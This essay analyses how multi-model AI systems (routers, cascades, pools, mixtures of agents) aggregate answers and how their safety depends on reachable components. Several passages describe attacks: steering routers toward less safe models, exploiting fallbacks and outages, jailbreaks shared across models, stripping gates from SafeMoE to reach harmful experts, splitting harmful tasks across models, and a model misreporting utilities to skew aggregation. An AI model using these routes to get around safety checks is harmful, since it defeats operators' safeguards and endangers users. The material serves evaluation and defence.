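| Cascade based on the small model's confidence | No, though the small model can force its answer by claiming enough confidence | No |
| Mixture of agents | It depends on what counts as the aggregator's view | The aggregator writes every answer |

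In a linear pool, a component with a large weight can force an outcome without being a dictator. Suppose its weight is 0.6. If it assigns answer A a probability of 1, the pool gives A at least 0.6, so A is the most probable answer regardless of the other components. But if it assigns 0.7 to A and 0.3 to B, and the other components all assign 1 to B, the pool gives A 0.42 and B 0.58, so B is the pool's most probable answer even though A is the component's.

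Sparse expert layers fit the definition poorly, because most experts don't produce a final answer that could be chosen or rejected. Even if each layer ran only one expert, the others would still have influence, because the input to each layer's gate depends partly on the experts in earlier layers. For example, an expert in the third layer can affect which expert runs in the fourth.

A mixture of agents is harder to classify, because the aggregator can ignore every draft. If its view is the answer it gives after reading the drafts, it is a dictator by definition, but this is uninformative because the other models may have produced that answer. It is clearly not a dictator if its view is the answer it would have given without drafts. In Wolf and colleagues' hardest reading test, honest drafts raised Mixtral's accuracy by about 55 percentage points, so they must have changed most of its answers.

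Pennock and Wellman describe a simpler version of this arrangement from statistics, a "supra Bayesian" who treats everyone else's opinion as evidence and whose updated belief becomes the group's. Suppose she starts at even odds on whether ibuprofen is dangerous with warfarin, and believes that three advisers are each right 80 percent of the time, independently. Two say it's dangerous and one says it's fine. She multiplies the odds of danger by 4 for each of the first two and divides them by 4 for the third, so she ends at 4 to 1, or 80 percent, that it's dangerous. If she instead believed that the adviser who said it's fine was wrong 80 percent of the time, she would end at 64 to 1, or 98 percent, from the same opinions.

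The supra Bayesian has the final say, but the advisers' influence depends on how reliable she thinks they are. An aggregator also has the final say, but it has no explicit record of how much weight it gives each model. An operator can measure a draft's influence by changing it and seeing how often the final answer changes.

### Preferences that go in a circle

Dividing authority between models can make a system's choices inconsistent even when each model is consistent. Suppose a company lets an AI system choose its web hosting from three plans. Plan A is the cheapest, C is the most secure, and B is in between. Model 1 ranks the plans mostly by price, with A first, B second and C third, while model 2 ranks them mostly by security, in the reverse order. The router sends choices between neighbouring plans to model 1 as routine, but sends the choice between A and C to model 2 because more is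 at stake.

The system therefore picks A over B, B over C, and C over A. Suppose the company has plan C and each switch costs $10, a fee small enough that it never changes either model's choice. A seller offers B, and model 1 accepts. The seller then offers A, and model 1 accepts again. When the seller offers C, model 2 accepts. The company has plan C again but has lost $30, and the seller can repeat the same offers.

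Even without fees, the order of comparison decides the result. If the system compares A with B and then the winner with C, it chooses C. Starting with B and C leads to A, and starting with A and C leads to B. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Arrow defended his requirement that the group have a consistent ranking partly because such a ranking makes choices independent of the path taken to them.

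Sen's theorem shows that the example is one case of a general problem. Econlib retells his story of two men and a copy of *Lady Chatterley's Lover*. Mr. Prude would most like nobody to read it, but would rather read it himself than let Mr. Lewd read it. Mr. Lewd would most like Prude to read it, but would rather read it himself than have nobody read it. If each man decides whether he reads it, the group prefers nobody reading to Prude reading, and Lewd reading to nobody reading. But both men prefer Prude reading to Lewd reading, so the group's preferences form a cycle.

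Sen proved that if at least two people each decide one pair of alternatives, and the group follows every unanimous preference, then some combinations of individual rankings produce a cycle. A router that gives both models at least one comparison meets these conditions, because a plan that both models prefer wins whichever one is asked. Every such router therefore produces a cycle for some pair of rankings.

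How much this matters depends on the product. If different customers ask about different plans, nobody pays to switch through the whole cycle of plans. An agent that makes many related choices for one company is more likely to do so. The operator can use one model for the whole task, present all three plans in one request, or keep a record of past choices so that the system doesn't pay to return to a plan it has left.

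Blending doesn't remove the problem if the weights depend on the input. Suppose model 1 values plans A, B and C at 2, 1 and 0, and model 2 values them at 0, 1 and 2. The system adds the values by weight and picks the plan with the higher total:

| Choice | Weights on models 1 and 2 | Totals | Winner |
|---|---|---|---|
| A or B | 0.8 and 0.2 | A 1.6, B 1.0 | A |
| B or C | 0.8 and 0.2 | B 1.0, C 0.4 | B |
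| A or C | 0.2 and 0.8 | A 0.4, C 1.6 | C |

Both models affect every choice, yet the system's preferences still form a cycle. In this example, the cycle occurs only if the weights favour model 1 on some choices and model 2 on others. If model 1's weight varied only between 0.6 and 0.9, the system would always prefer A to B and B to C.

With fixed weights, a cycle is impossible whatever the models' values are, because each plan has a single total (1.6, 1.0 and 0.4 with weights of 0.8 and 0.2) and the totals put the plans in order. Lee and colleagues trace this way of adding up utilities to the economist John Harsanyi's work of 1955. Harsanyi proved that if each member and the group maximise expected utility, and the group is indifferent between two options whenever every member is, then the group's utility must be a weighted sum of the members' utilities.

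### Fair weights and the problem of scale

A fixed weighted sum needs utilities on a common scale, which component models don't supply. Arrow thought it made no sense to add one person's utility to another's. If model 2's values were 0, 100 and 200 instead of 0, 1 and 2, they would express the same preferences, but with weights of 0.8 and 0.2 the totals would be 1.6, 20.8 and 40. Model 2's preferences would then decide every choice despite its small weight, making it close to a dictator just because its numbers were bigger.

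Garrabrant (2022), in *Geometric Rationality*, a series of essays, favours multiplying utilities instead, which removes this problem. The group picks the option with the highest weighted geometric mean, so each member's utility is raised to the power of its weight and the results are multiplied. If one member's numbers are all 100 times larger, every option's score rises by the same factor and the choice stays the same. (This requires an agreed zero point for each member, because adding a constant to a member's utilities can change the result.)

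The essay *Respecting your Local Preferences* applies this to two parts of one person, one that wants to save the world and has 2/3 of the power, and one that wants to play video games and has 1/3. The person may be in any of five worlds. An hour of effort does one unit of good in the first world, two in the second, and so on up to five in the fifth. The essay then multiplies the first part's utility by an enormous constant. In a weighted sum, a large enough constant would leave no time for games in any world. With the geometric mean, the constant doesn't affect which division is best. The person works on saving the world in the third, fourth and fifth worlds and plays games in the first two. Leaving out the constant and a final cube root, that division scores 12² × 2 = 288, compared with 196 if the person also works in the second world and 243 if they also play games in the third.

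Under this rule, the group sometimes prefers a coin toss to any certain outcome. Suppose the utilities of A, B and C are 1, 0.4 and 0 for model 1, and 0, 0.4 and 1 for model 2. With equal weights, the products are 0 for A, 0.16 for B and 0 for C. A fair coin toss between A and C gives each model an expected utility of 0.5, for a product of 0.25, so the group chooses the toss. Someone who maximises expected utility never strictly prefers a gamble to all of its possible results. In *Geometric Rationality is Not VNM Rational*, Garrabrant accepts this consequence and rejects the standard axioms of expected utility, which Harsanyi's theorem relies on.

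The coin toss here is a random dictatorship in which each model has an equal chance of deciding. But if both models value B at 0.9, B's product is 0.81 and the group is certain to pick it. The geometric rule can therefore pick both models' second choice, which a random dictatorship would not pick.

By Hylland's theorem, this advantage makes the rule open to manipulation. If model 1 reports a utility of only 0.2 for B, the lottery with the highest product gives A a probability of 0.375 and B the rest. Model 1's true expected utility rises from 0.90 to about 0.94, and model 2's falls from 0.90 to about 0.56. An operator who can't check the models' reports has to choose between a rule that finds good compromises and one under which no model can gain by misreporting.

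Garrabrant also counts Thompson sampling as a geometric method. It picks each option with the probability that the option is the best one. A gate using it that estimates an 80 percent chance that model 1 is better for a request would send the request to model 1 with probability 0.8. If this estimate is accurate, the gate picks the better model 68 percent of the time (0.8² + 0.2²), compared with 80 percent for top-one gating. But the operator keeps collecting evidence about model 2, which top-one gating would never use on such requests.

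### Whether the gate holds the power

When the models disagree, the gate's choice of model determines the result, so one could argue that the gate is the real dictator. An operator who wanted every customer on hosting plan A could send every comparison to model 1 without changing either model.

The gate can only return an answer that some component gives. If both models recommend plan C, no routing rule will produce a recommendation for plan A. If an attacker replaces model 1 with a version that always recommends the attacker's plan, the user gets that recommendation on every question that goes to model 1.

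A gate that reads only the input also has no preference to impose. It sends the choice between A and C to model 2 whether model 2 would choose A or C, so it doesn't favour either plan. Similarly, the hat in Gibbard's scheme determines whose ballot counts, but it would be strange to call the hat a dictator.

This reply doesn't apply to the people who set the gate. An operator usually has preferences about cost and quality, and may also have preferences about the answers. An operator who can predict how each model will answer can choose the answer by choosing the model. Otherwise the operator decides only which model answers, which is a weaker power. Over time, the operator may learn to predict the answers from logs of how each model tends to respond.

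The reply also fails for gates that read the answers. A judge that ranks drafts and returns the one it ranks highest does favour some outcomes over others, and its ranking prevails whatever the drafting models would have preferred. If the judge counts as a member of the group, it meets Arrow's definition of a dictator among the available drafts, though the other models still determine which drafts are available.

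A company that offers a single model also has power over its answers, because it chose and trained the model. A router lets the company move decisions from one model to another without retraining anything. In the earlier example of a router that weighs quality against price, raising the penalty from 0.01 to 0.05 for each cent moved a request from the large model to the medium one. Tests of the individual models would show no change, so an outsider trying to find out who decides also needs to know the router's rule and when it last changed.

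## Whether the least safe model within reach sets the system's safety

Moving a request from one model to another changes the chance of a harmful answer. How unsafe this makes the system depends on whether one considers the average request or the worst one a user can find.

Suppose each request goes to a single model. Write sᵢ for the share of requests that component i answers, and hᵢ for its harm rate on those requests. Then

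average harm rate = s₁h₁ + s₂h₂ + … + sₙhₙ

The worst case ignores the shares. Write hᵢ(x) for the probability that component i gives a harmful answer to request x. Then

worst case = the highest hᵢ(x) over every component i and every request x that can reach it

If model 1 answers 90 percent of requests with a harm rate of 0.1 percent, and model 2 answers the other 10 percent with a harm rate of 5 percent, the average harm rate is 0.09 + 0.50 = 0.59 percent. If we assume for simplicity that each model's harm rate is the same on every request, the worst case is 5 percent. If the operator cuts model 2's share to 1 percent, the average falls to about 0.15 percent, but the worst case is still 5 percent.

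If attempts are independent, a user who can always reach model 2 and tries 20 times to get a harmful answer succeeds at least once with probability 1 − 0.95²⁰, or 64 percent. With model 1 alone, the probability is 1 − 0.999²⁰, or 2 percent. If the router chooses the model for each request, it is 11 percent.

Whether the attempts are independent matters a lot. A harm rate of 5 percent could also mean that the model always answers one dangerous question in 20 and always refuses the rest. Asking a randomly chosen dangerous question 20 times would then succeed only 5 percent of the time. Real models probably fall between these extremes, since rewording a question only sometimes changes the answer.

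### When the claim holds

The claim that a system is only as safe as its least safe reachable component fits the case of this persistent user well. It depends on three conditions: the user can steer requests to that component or keep trying until one reaches it, one harmful answer is enough to do the damage, and nothing later in the system catches that answer.

*RerouteGuard* (Zhang, Xu and colleagues, 2026) found that attackers can steer existing routers to a different model, including a less safe one, although steering them to a more expensive model was easier. A router that resists half of these attempts only slows the attacker down. In the example, the chance of success over 20 attempts falls from 64 to 40 percent, but about 40 attempts bring it back to 64 percent.

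One failure is enough to cause serious harm when the answer is a set of instructions for a weapon. The harm from mediocre advice about sore knees adds up over many users, so the average is a better measure of it. But the average can hide differences between groups of users. If everyone on a free plan gets model 2 after the tenth message of the day, their harm rate from then on is 5 percent, whatever the system's average. Abbas and colleagues argue that limits on severe harms should hold for each affected group separately, regardless of how much a request earns the operator.

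Checking a model's answers before they reach the user can greatly reduce the risk. If a filter blocks 90 percent of model 2's harmful answers, the chance that one gets through falls to 0.5 percent per attempt and about 10 percent over 20 attempts. A cascade often has no such check on the small model's confident mistakes, because it doesn't send those answers to the larger model.

### What counts as within reach

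Requests can also reach a component without the router choosing it. Many products let users pick a model from a menu. A smaller model may take over when a user reaches a usage limit, as in ChatGPT, and a user who prefers that model can use up the limit on purpose. A backup model may answer during an outage. If it runs for one hour a year, it handles about 0.01 percent of requests and barely affects the system's average safety, but during that hour it answers everyone, including any attacker who notices the outage.

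Work can also reach a weaker model when the main agent hands part of a job to a cheaper sub-agent without the user asking. Wang and Mannby found that systems that delegate reading to a weaker model can make errors at close to that model's rate. In their study, using an equally strong sub-agent or checking the original source removed most or all of the problem.

The set of reachable models can also change quickly. An engineer can make an old model reachable by adding it to the list of backups, without changing the router or any model.

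### No single ranking of safety

Calling one model the least safe assumes that one ranking of the models covers every kind of harm. The less capable model may be the safer one for misuse, as with Claude Fable 5's fallback. This can be true even if the less capable model refuses less often. Suppose a strong model answers 1 percent of dangerous virology requests, and half of those answers would work. A weak model answers 10 percent, but only 1 percent of those answers would work. The chance of getting working help is then 0.5 percent from the strong model and 0.1 percent from the weak one.

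For a user in distress, the ranking may be the other way round. Suppose the harm rates are:

| Kind of request | Strong model | Weak model |
|---|---|---|
| Emotional distress | 1% | 8% |
| Virology | 5% | 0.5% |

Alone, the strong model has a worst case of 5 percent and the weak one 8 percent. A router that sends messages from people in distress to the strong model and virology requests to the weak one does better than either, with a worst case of 1 percent. The simple claim can't account for this because it treats safety as a property of the component, whereas the worst-case formula counts only the requests that can reach each component. The advantage holds only if the router recognises both kinds of request. If a message from someone in distress can reach the weak model, the worst case is 8 percent again.

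### A pool with a veto

Blending can also make a system safer than its worst member. Kalai, Kalai and Zamir (2025), in *Consensus Sampling for Safer Generative AI*, designed a pool that returns an answer only if several models could plausibly have written it. The operator chooses s, the number of models assumed to be safe, without having to know which ones they are. In each round, the system picks one of the models at random, has it write an answer, and computes the probability that every model would have given that same answer. It returns the answer with probability

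(average of the s lowest probabilities) ÷ (average of all the probabilities)

Otherwise it tries again. If no answer passes after R rounds, the user gets no answer.

In the earlier tables, one model gave good, vague and harmful answers probabilities of 0.70, 0.29 and 0.01, and the other gave them 0.30, 0.10 and 0.60. Suppose a third model gives them 0.60, 0.38 and 0.02, and s is 2. The three probabilities for the harmful answer average 0.21, and the two lowest average 0.015, so a harmful answer passes 7 percent of the time. A good answer passes 84 percent of the time. With up to three rounds, the user gets a harmful answer 2.2 percent of the time and no answer 3.9 percent of the time. A linear pool with equal weights would give a harmful answer 21 percent of the time.

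Kalai and colleagues prove that the risk is at most R times the average risk of the s safest models, which is 3 × 1.5 = 4.5 percent here. The worst model's 60 percent risk doesn't affect this bound, which would be the same if that risk were 100 percent.

Kalai and colleagues tested their method on images from three sources, in what they call a sanity check. One source hid a made-up credit card number in every image, so picking a source at random would give an unsafe image a third of the time. In tests on 30 prompts, their method never returned an unsafe image. With one round it returned no image for 37 percent of the prompts, but with four rounds it returned an image for every prompt. Because the test was small, the true rate of unsafe images could still be as high as 12 percent. The bad source was also easy to detect, since it gave its own image a probability of 1 and every other image a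 probability of zero.

For chatbots, the main obstacle is that safe models may rarely assign similar probabilities to the exact wording of a long answer. If one model writes a 100-token answer and each of the others gives every token a probability 10 percent lower, their probabilities for the whole answer are almost 40,000 times lower, and the system nearly always rejects it. The method suits short answers and yes-or-no decisions better.

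The pool also can't help when the models share a weakness. An attacker who plants a backdoor (a hidden trigger for bad behaviour) in one model of three gains little, but a jailbreak that works on all three still succeeds. The guarantee covers only one request at a time. If each attempt has a 2.2 percent chance of success, an attacker who makes 20 independent attempts has a 36 percent chance of succeeding at least once. A follow-up method in *Towards Provably Secure Generative AI* (2025) tries to lower the risk by identifying models that are unsafe for a particular task and excluding them from the group's decision.

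### Safe answers from unsafe experts

Consensus sampling needs some safe members. SafeMoE, which Hashemzadeh, Huang and colleagues (2026) present in *Dialectics of Alignment*, has none among its experts. (It shares only its name with the fine-tuning method mentioned in the section on sparse expert layers.)

They started from Mistral-7B, a small open model, and trained 18 adapters on harmful answers, each on a different subject such as cybercrime or animal abuse. They then froze the adapters and put a gate at every layer. For each token, the gate picks two adapters and adds their weighted outputs to what the base model computes at that layer. The researchers trained only the gates, using 800 safe and informative answers that GPT-4 had written on four of the subjects. GPT-4o then judged the system's answers to harmful requests:

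| System | Safe answers | Informativeness of safe answers (1 to 10) |
|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B, unmodified | 17.4% | 5.6 |
| Single experts without the gates | 2.8% | 7.5 |
| SafeMoE with 18 experts | 90.8% | 8.1 |

The system did about as well on subjects for which the gates' training data contained no safe answers. Claude Opus, used as a second judge, rated the system even safer, at 95.3 percent, but it also rated the unmodified model safer than the first judge did.

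A gate only sets how much of each adapter's output goes into the sum, so it can't write anything itself. According to the researchers, the adapters hold detailed knowledge of their subjects, and the gates learn mixtures that use this knowledge while steering the text away from harm. An adapter trained on cybercrime answers, for example, has presumably learned the subject's facts and vocabulary as well as a tendency to help with cybercrime.

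Their control experiments mostly support this. With four experts, SafeMoE gave safe answers to 83.5 percent of requests on the four training subjects. When they replaced the harmful adapters with random ones and trained the gates in the same way, 80.5 percent of answers were still safe, but informativeness fell from 7.5 to 1.1. The gates therefore seem to supply most of the safety and the adapters most of the content, although some of the random-adapter answers may have been safe only because they contained so little information. A single adapter trained on all the harmful and safe answers together gave safe answers 9.5 percent of the time, so keeping the harmful material separate from the safe examples matters.

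The harmful data isn't essential. Experts trained on 8,000 safe answers gave safe responses 84 to 94 percent of the time, depending on the subject, and were slightly more informative. Hashemzadeh and colleagues prefer harmful data because it is cheaper and easier to get.

The result depends on how often the gate chooses an adapter. When it chose one for each token, 84 percent of answers were safe, but far fewer were when it chose one for the whole answer. This is the expected result for hard selection if the least safe component sets the system's safety, because choosing among components doesn't help when all of them are unsafe. SafeMoE avoids this problem by never letting one expert decide a whole answer.

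It is less clear how well the gates resist attack. An automated attacker that kept rewording its requests succeeded on 1 percent of HarmBench requests but 25 percent of requests from the dataset that supplied the harmful training answers. The paper's conclusion calls the system robust but cites only the first figure.

The harmful knowledge also stays in the experts, as the researchers acknowledge. Someone who can only send requests has to go through the gates, but someone with a copy of the model's files can remove them and use the experts directly. The system's worst case therefore depends on which kind of access a person has. Ordinary safety training has a milder form of this weakness, because some of the safety it adds to expert layers also lies in the gates.

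### Harmless parts that combine into a harmful whole

A system can also be less safe than any of its parts. In an earlier example, two models never recommended a dangerous drug, but a system that averaged them word by word recommended one a quarter of the time. Something similar can happen when agents share a task.

*Safety is Non-Compositional* (Spera, 2026) describes a system by its capabilities and a list of rules. Each rule names some capabilities that together produce a new one. Applying the rules until nothing new appears gives everything the system can do. Suppose one agent can read customer records, another can send email outside the company, and a rule combines these two capabilities into the ability to leak the records. Each agent passes a safety check by itself because it can't leak anything alone, but the two together fail.

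The proof needs only three capabilities and one such rule, and Spera grants that the basic observation is old in fields such as computer security. In 900 recorded tasks from two public benchmarks, 42.6 percent included a step that needed several capabilities at once. Such dependencies are therefore common, but the figure doesn't show how often they are dangerous. Spera suggests pooling all the agents' capabilities and checking the combined list, which a computer can do quickly. Spera works at a company called Minerva CQ, and a provisional patent covers the method. The check relies on a written list of rules, so it will miss dangers that nobody has thought of.

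*Pandora's Toolbox Or Why Agent Safety Cannot Be Verified* (2026) proves that no list of approved agents can guarantee that a pair of agents is safe if and only if both are on the list. For example, agent A1 has a dangerous file locked with one key, and A2 has another locked with a different key. B1 has the key to A1's file, and B2 has the key to A2's. A1 and B2 can do no harm together, so both must be on the list, and so must A2 and B1 for the same reason. But the list then also approves A1 and B1 as a pair, and together they can open the first file. Leaving B1 and B2 off the list would prevent this, but it would also ban the harmless pairs.

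People can also combine models themselves. *Adversaries Can Misuse Combinations of Safe Models* (Jones, Dragan and Steinhardt, 2024) found that splitting a harmful task between two models could succeed far more often than using either model alone. The two models may belong to different companies, so neither company sees the whole task. A monitor that read every model's inputs would catch more of this misuse, but companies have obvious reasons not to share that much with each other.

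### Testing every path

Abbas and colleagues argue that the thing to evaluate is the whole policy that decides which models, documents, checks and people a request involves. A router can be right about most requests and still send exactly the wrong ones, the rare and serious cases, to the cheap model. An operator who takes this seriously has to start by listing every path a request can take, including those that few requests do:

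| Path | What sends a request there | What to test it on |
|---|---|---|
| Router's choice | Ordinary use | The requests each model normally gets, and others reworded to change the choice |
| Model menu | The user's selection | Every kind of request, since no router filters them |
| Usage-limit fallback | Enough earlier messages | Every kind of request, including conversations that another model began |
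| Outage backup | A failure of the main model | Every kind of request, with any checks that would fail at the same time switched off |
| Safety fallback | An alarm from a classifier | Flagged requests, which are far riskier than ordinary ones |
| Sub-agent | The main agent's decision to delegate | The documents it would read, including misleading ones |

Sampling ordinary traffic doesn't adequately cover these paths. If a backup gets 0.1 percent of requests, a sample of 3,000 requests includes about three that the backup answered. Even if the backup's harm rate is 5 percent, there is an 86 percent chance that none of those three answers is harmful. The operator therefore has to send test requests down each path deliberately. To be 95 percent confident that one path's harm rate is below 0.1 percent, the operator needs about 3,000 test requests without a single harmful answer, so testing six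 paths takes about 18,000.

Each component also needs testing on requests that the router wouldn't normally send it. Model 2's harm rate of 5 percent might be low only because the router sends it easy questions. If the rate is 30 percent on requests written to get around its safety training, a user who can get the router to send it those requests has a 99.9 percent chance of at least one harmful response in 20 independent attempts.

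Tests of single components can make a system look either more dangerous or safer than it is. SafeMoE's experts would fail any such test, although the assembled system mostly gives safe answers. The agents in Spera's proof would pass, although the pair is dangerous. The operator has to test the assembled system as well, with the same gates, filters and limits that users will encounter. If the system drops a filter when it is busy, the operator also has to test it under heavy load.

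All of this needs repeating when a component changes, including the router's threshold, the search index or the tools. In the example at the start of this section, a new threshold that raises model 2's share from 10 to 30 percent increases the average harm rate from 0.59 to 1.57 percent, even though both models are unchanged. The effect of compressing a model to save memory can be harder to judge. Average accuracy may hardly fall, but Abbas and colleagues warn that the loss may be concentrated in rare, serious cases.

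They suggest running a fixed set of requests after every update, along with a fresh set that differs from earlier inputs, and counting how many requests get a different type of outcome, such as an answer instead of a referral to a person. Suppose 40 of 1,000 requests that used to go to a human reviewer now get an immediate answer, and 40 others now go to the reviewer. The number of referrals is the same even though 8 percent of the outcomes changed, and someone should look at those 80 requests. The count misses answers that were right before the update and wrong after it, so the operator also has to score the answers themselves.
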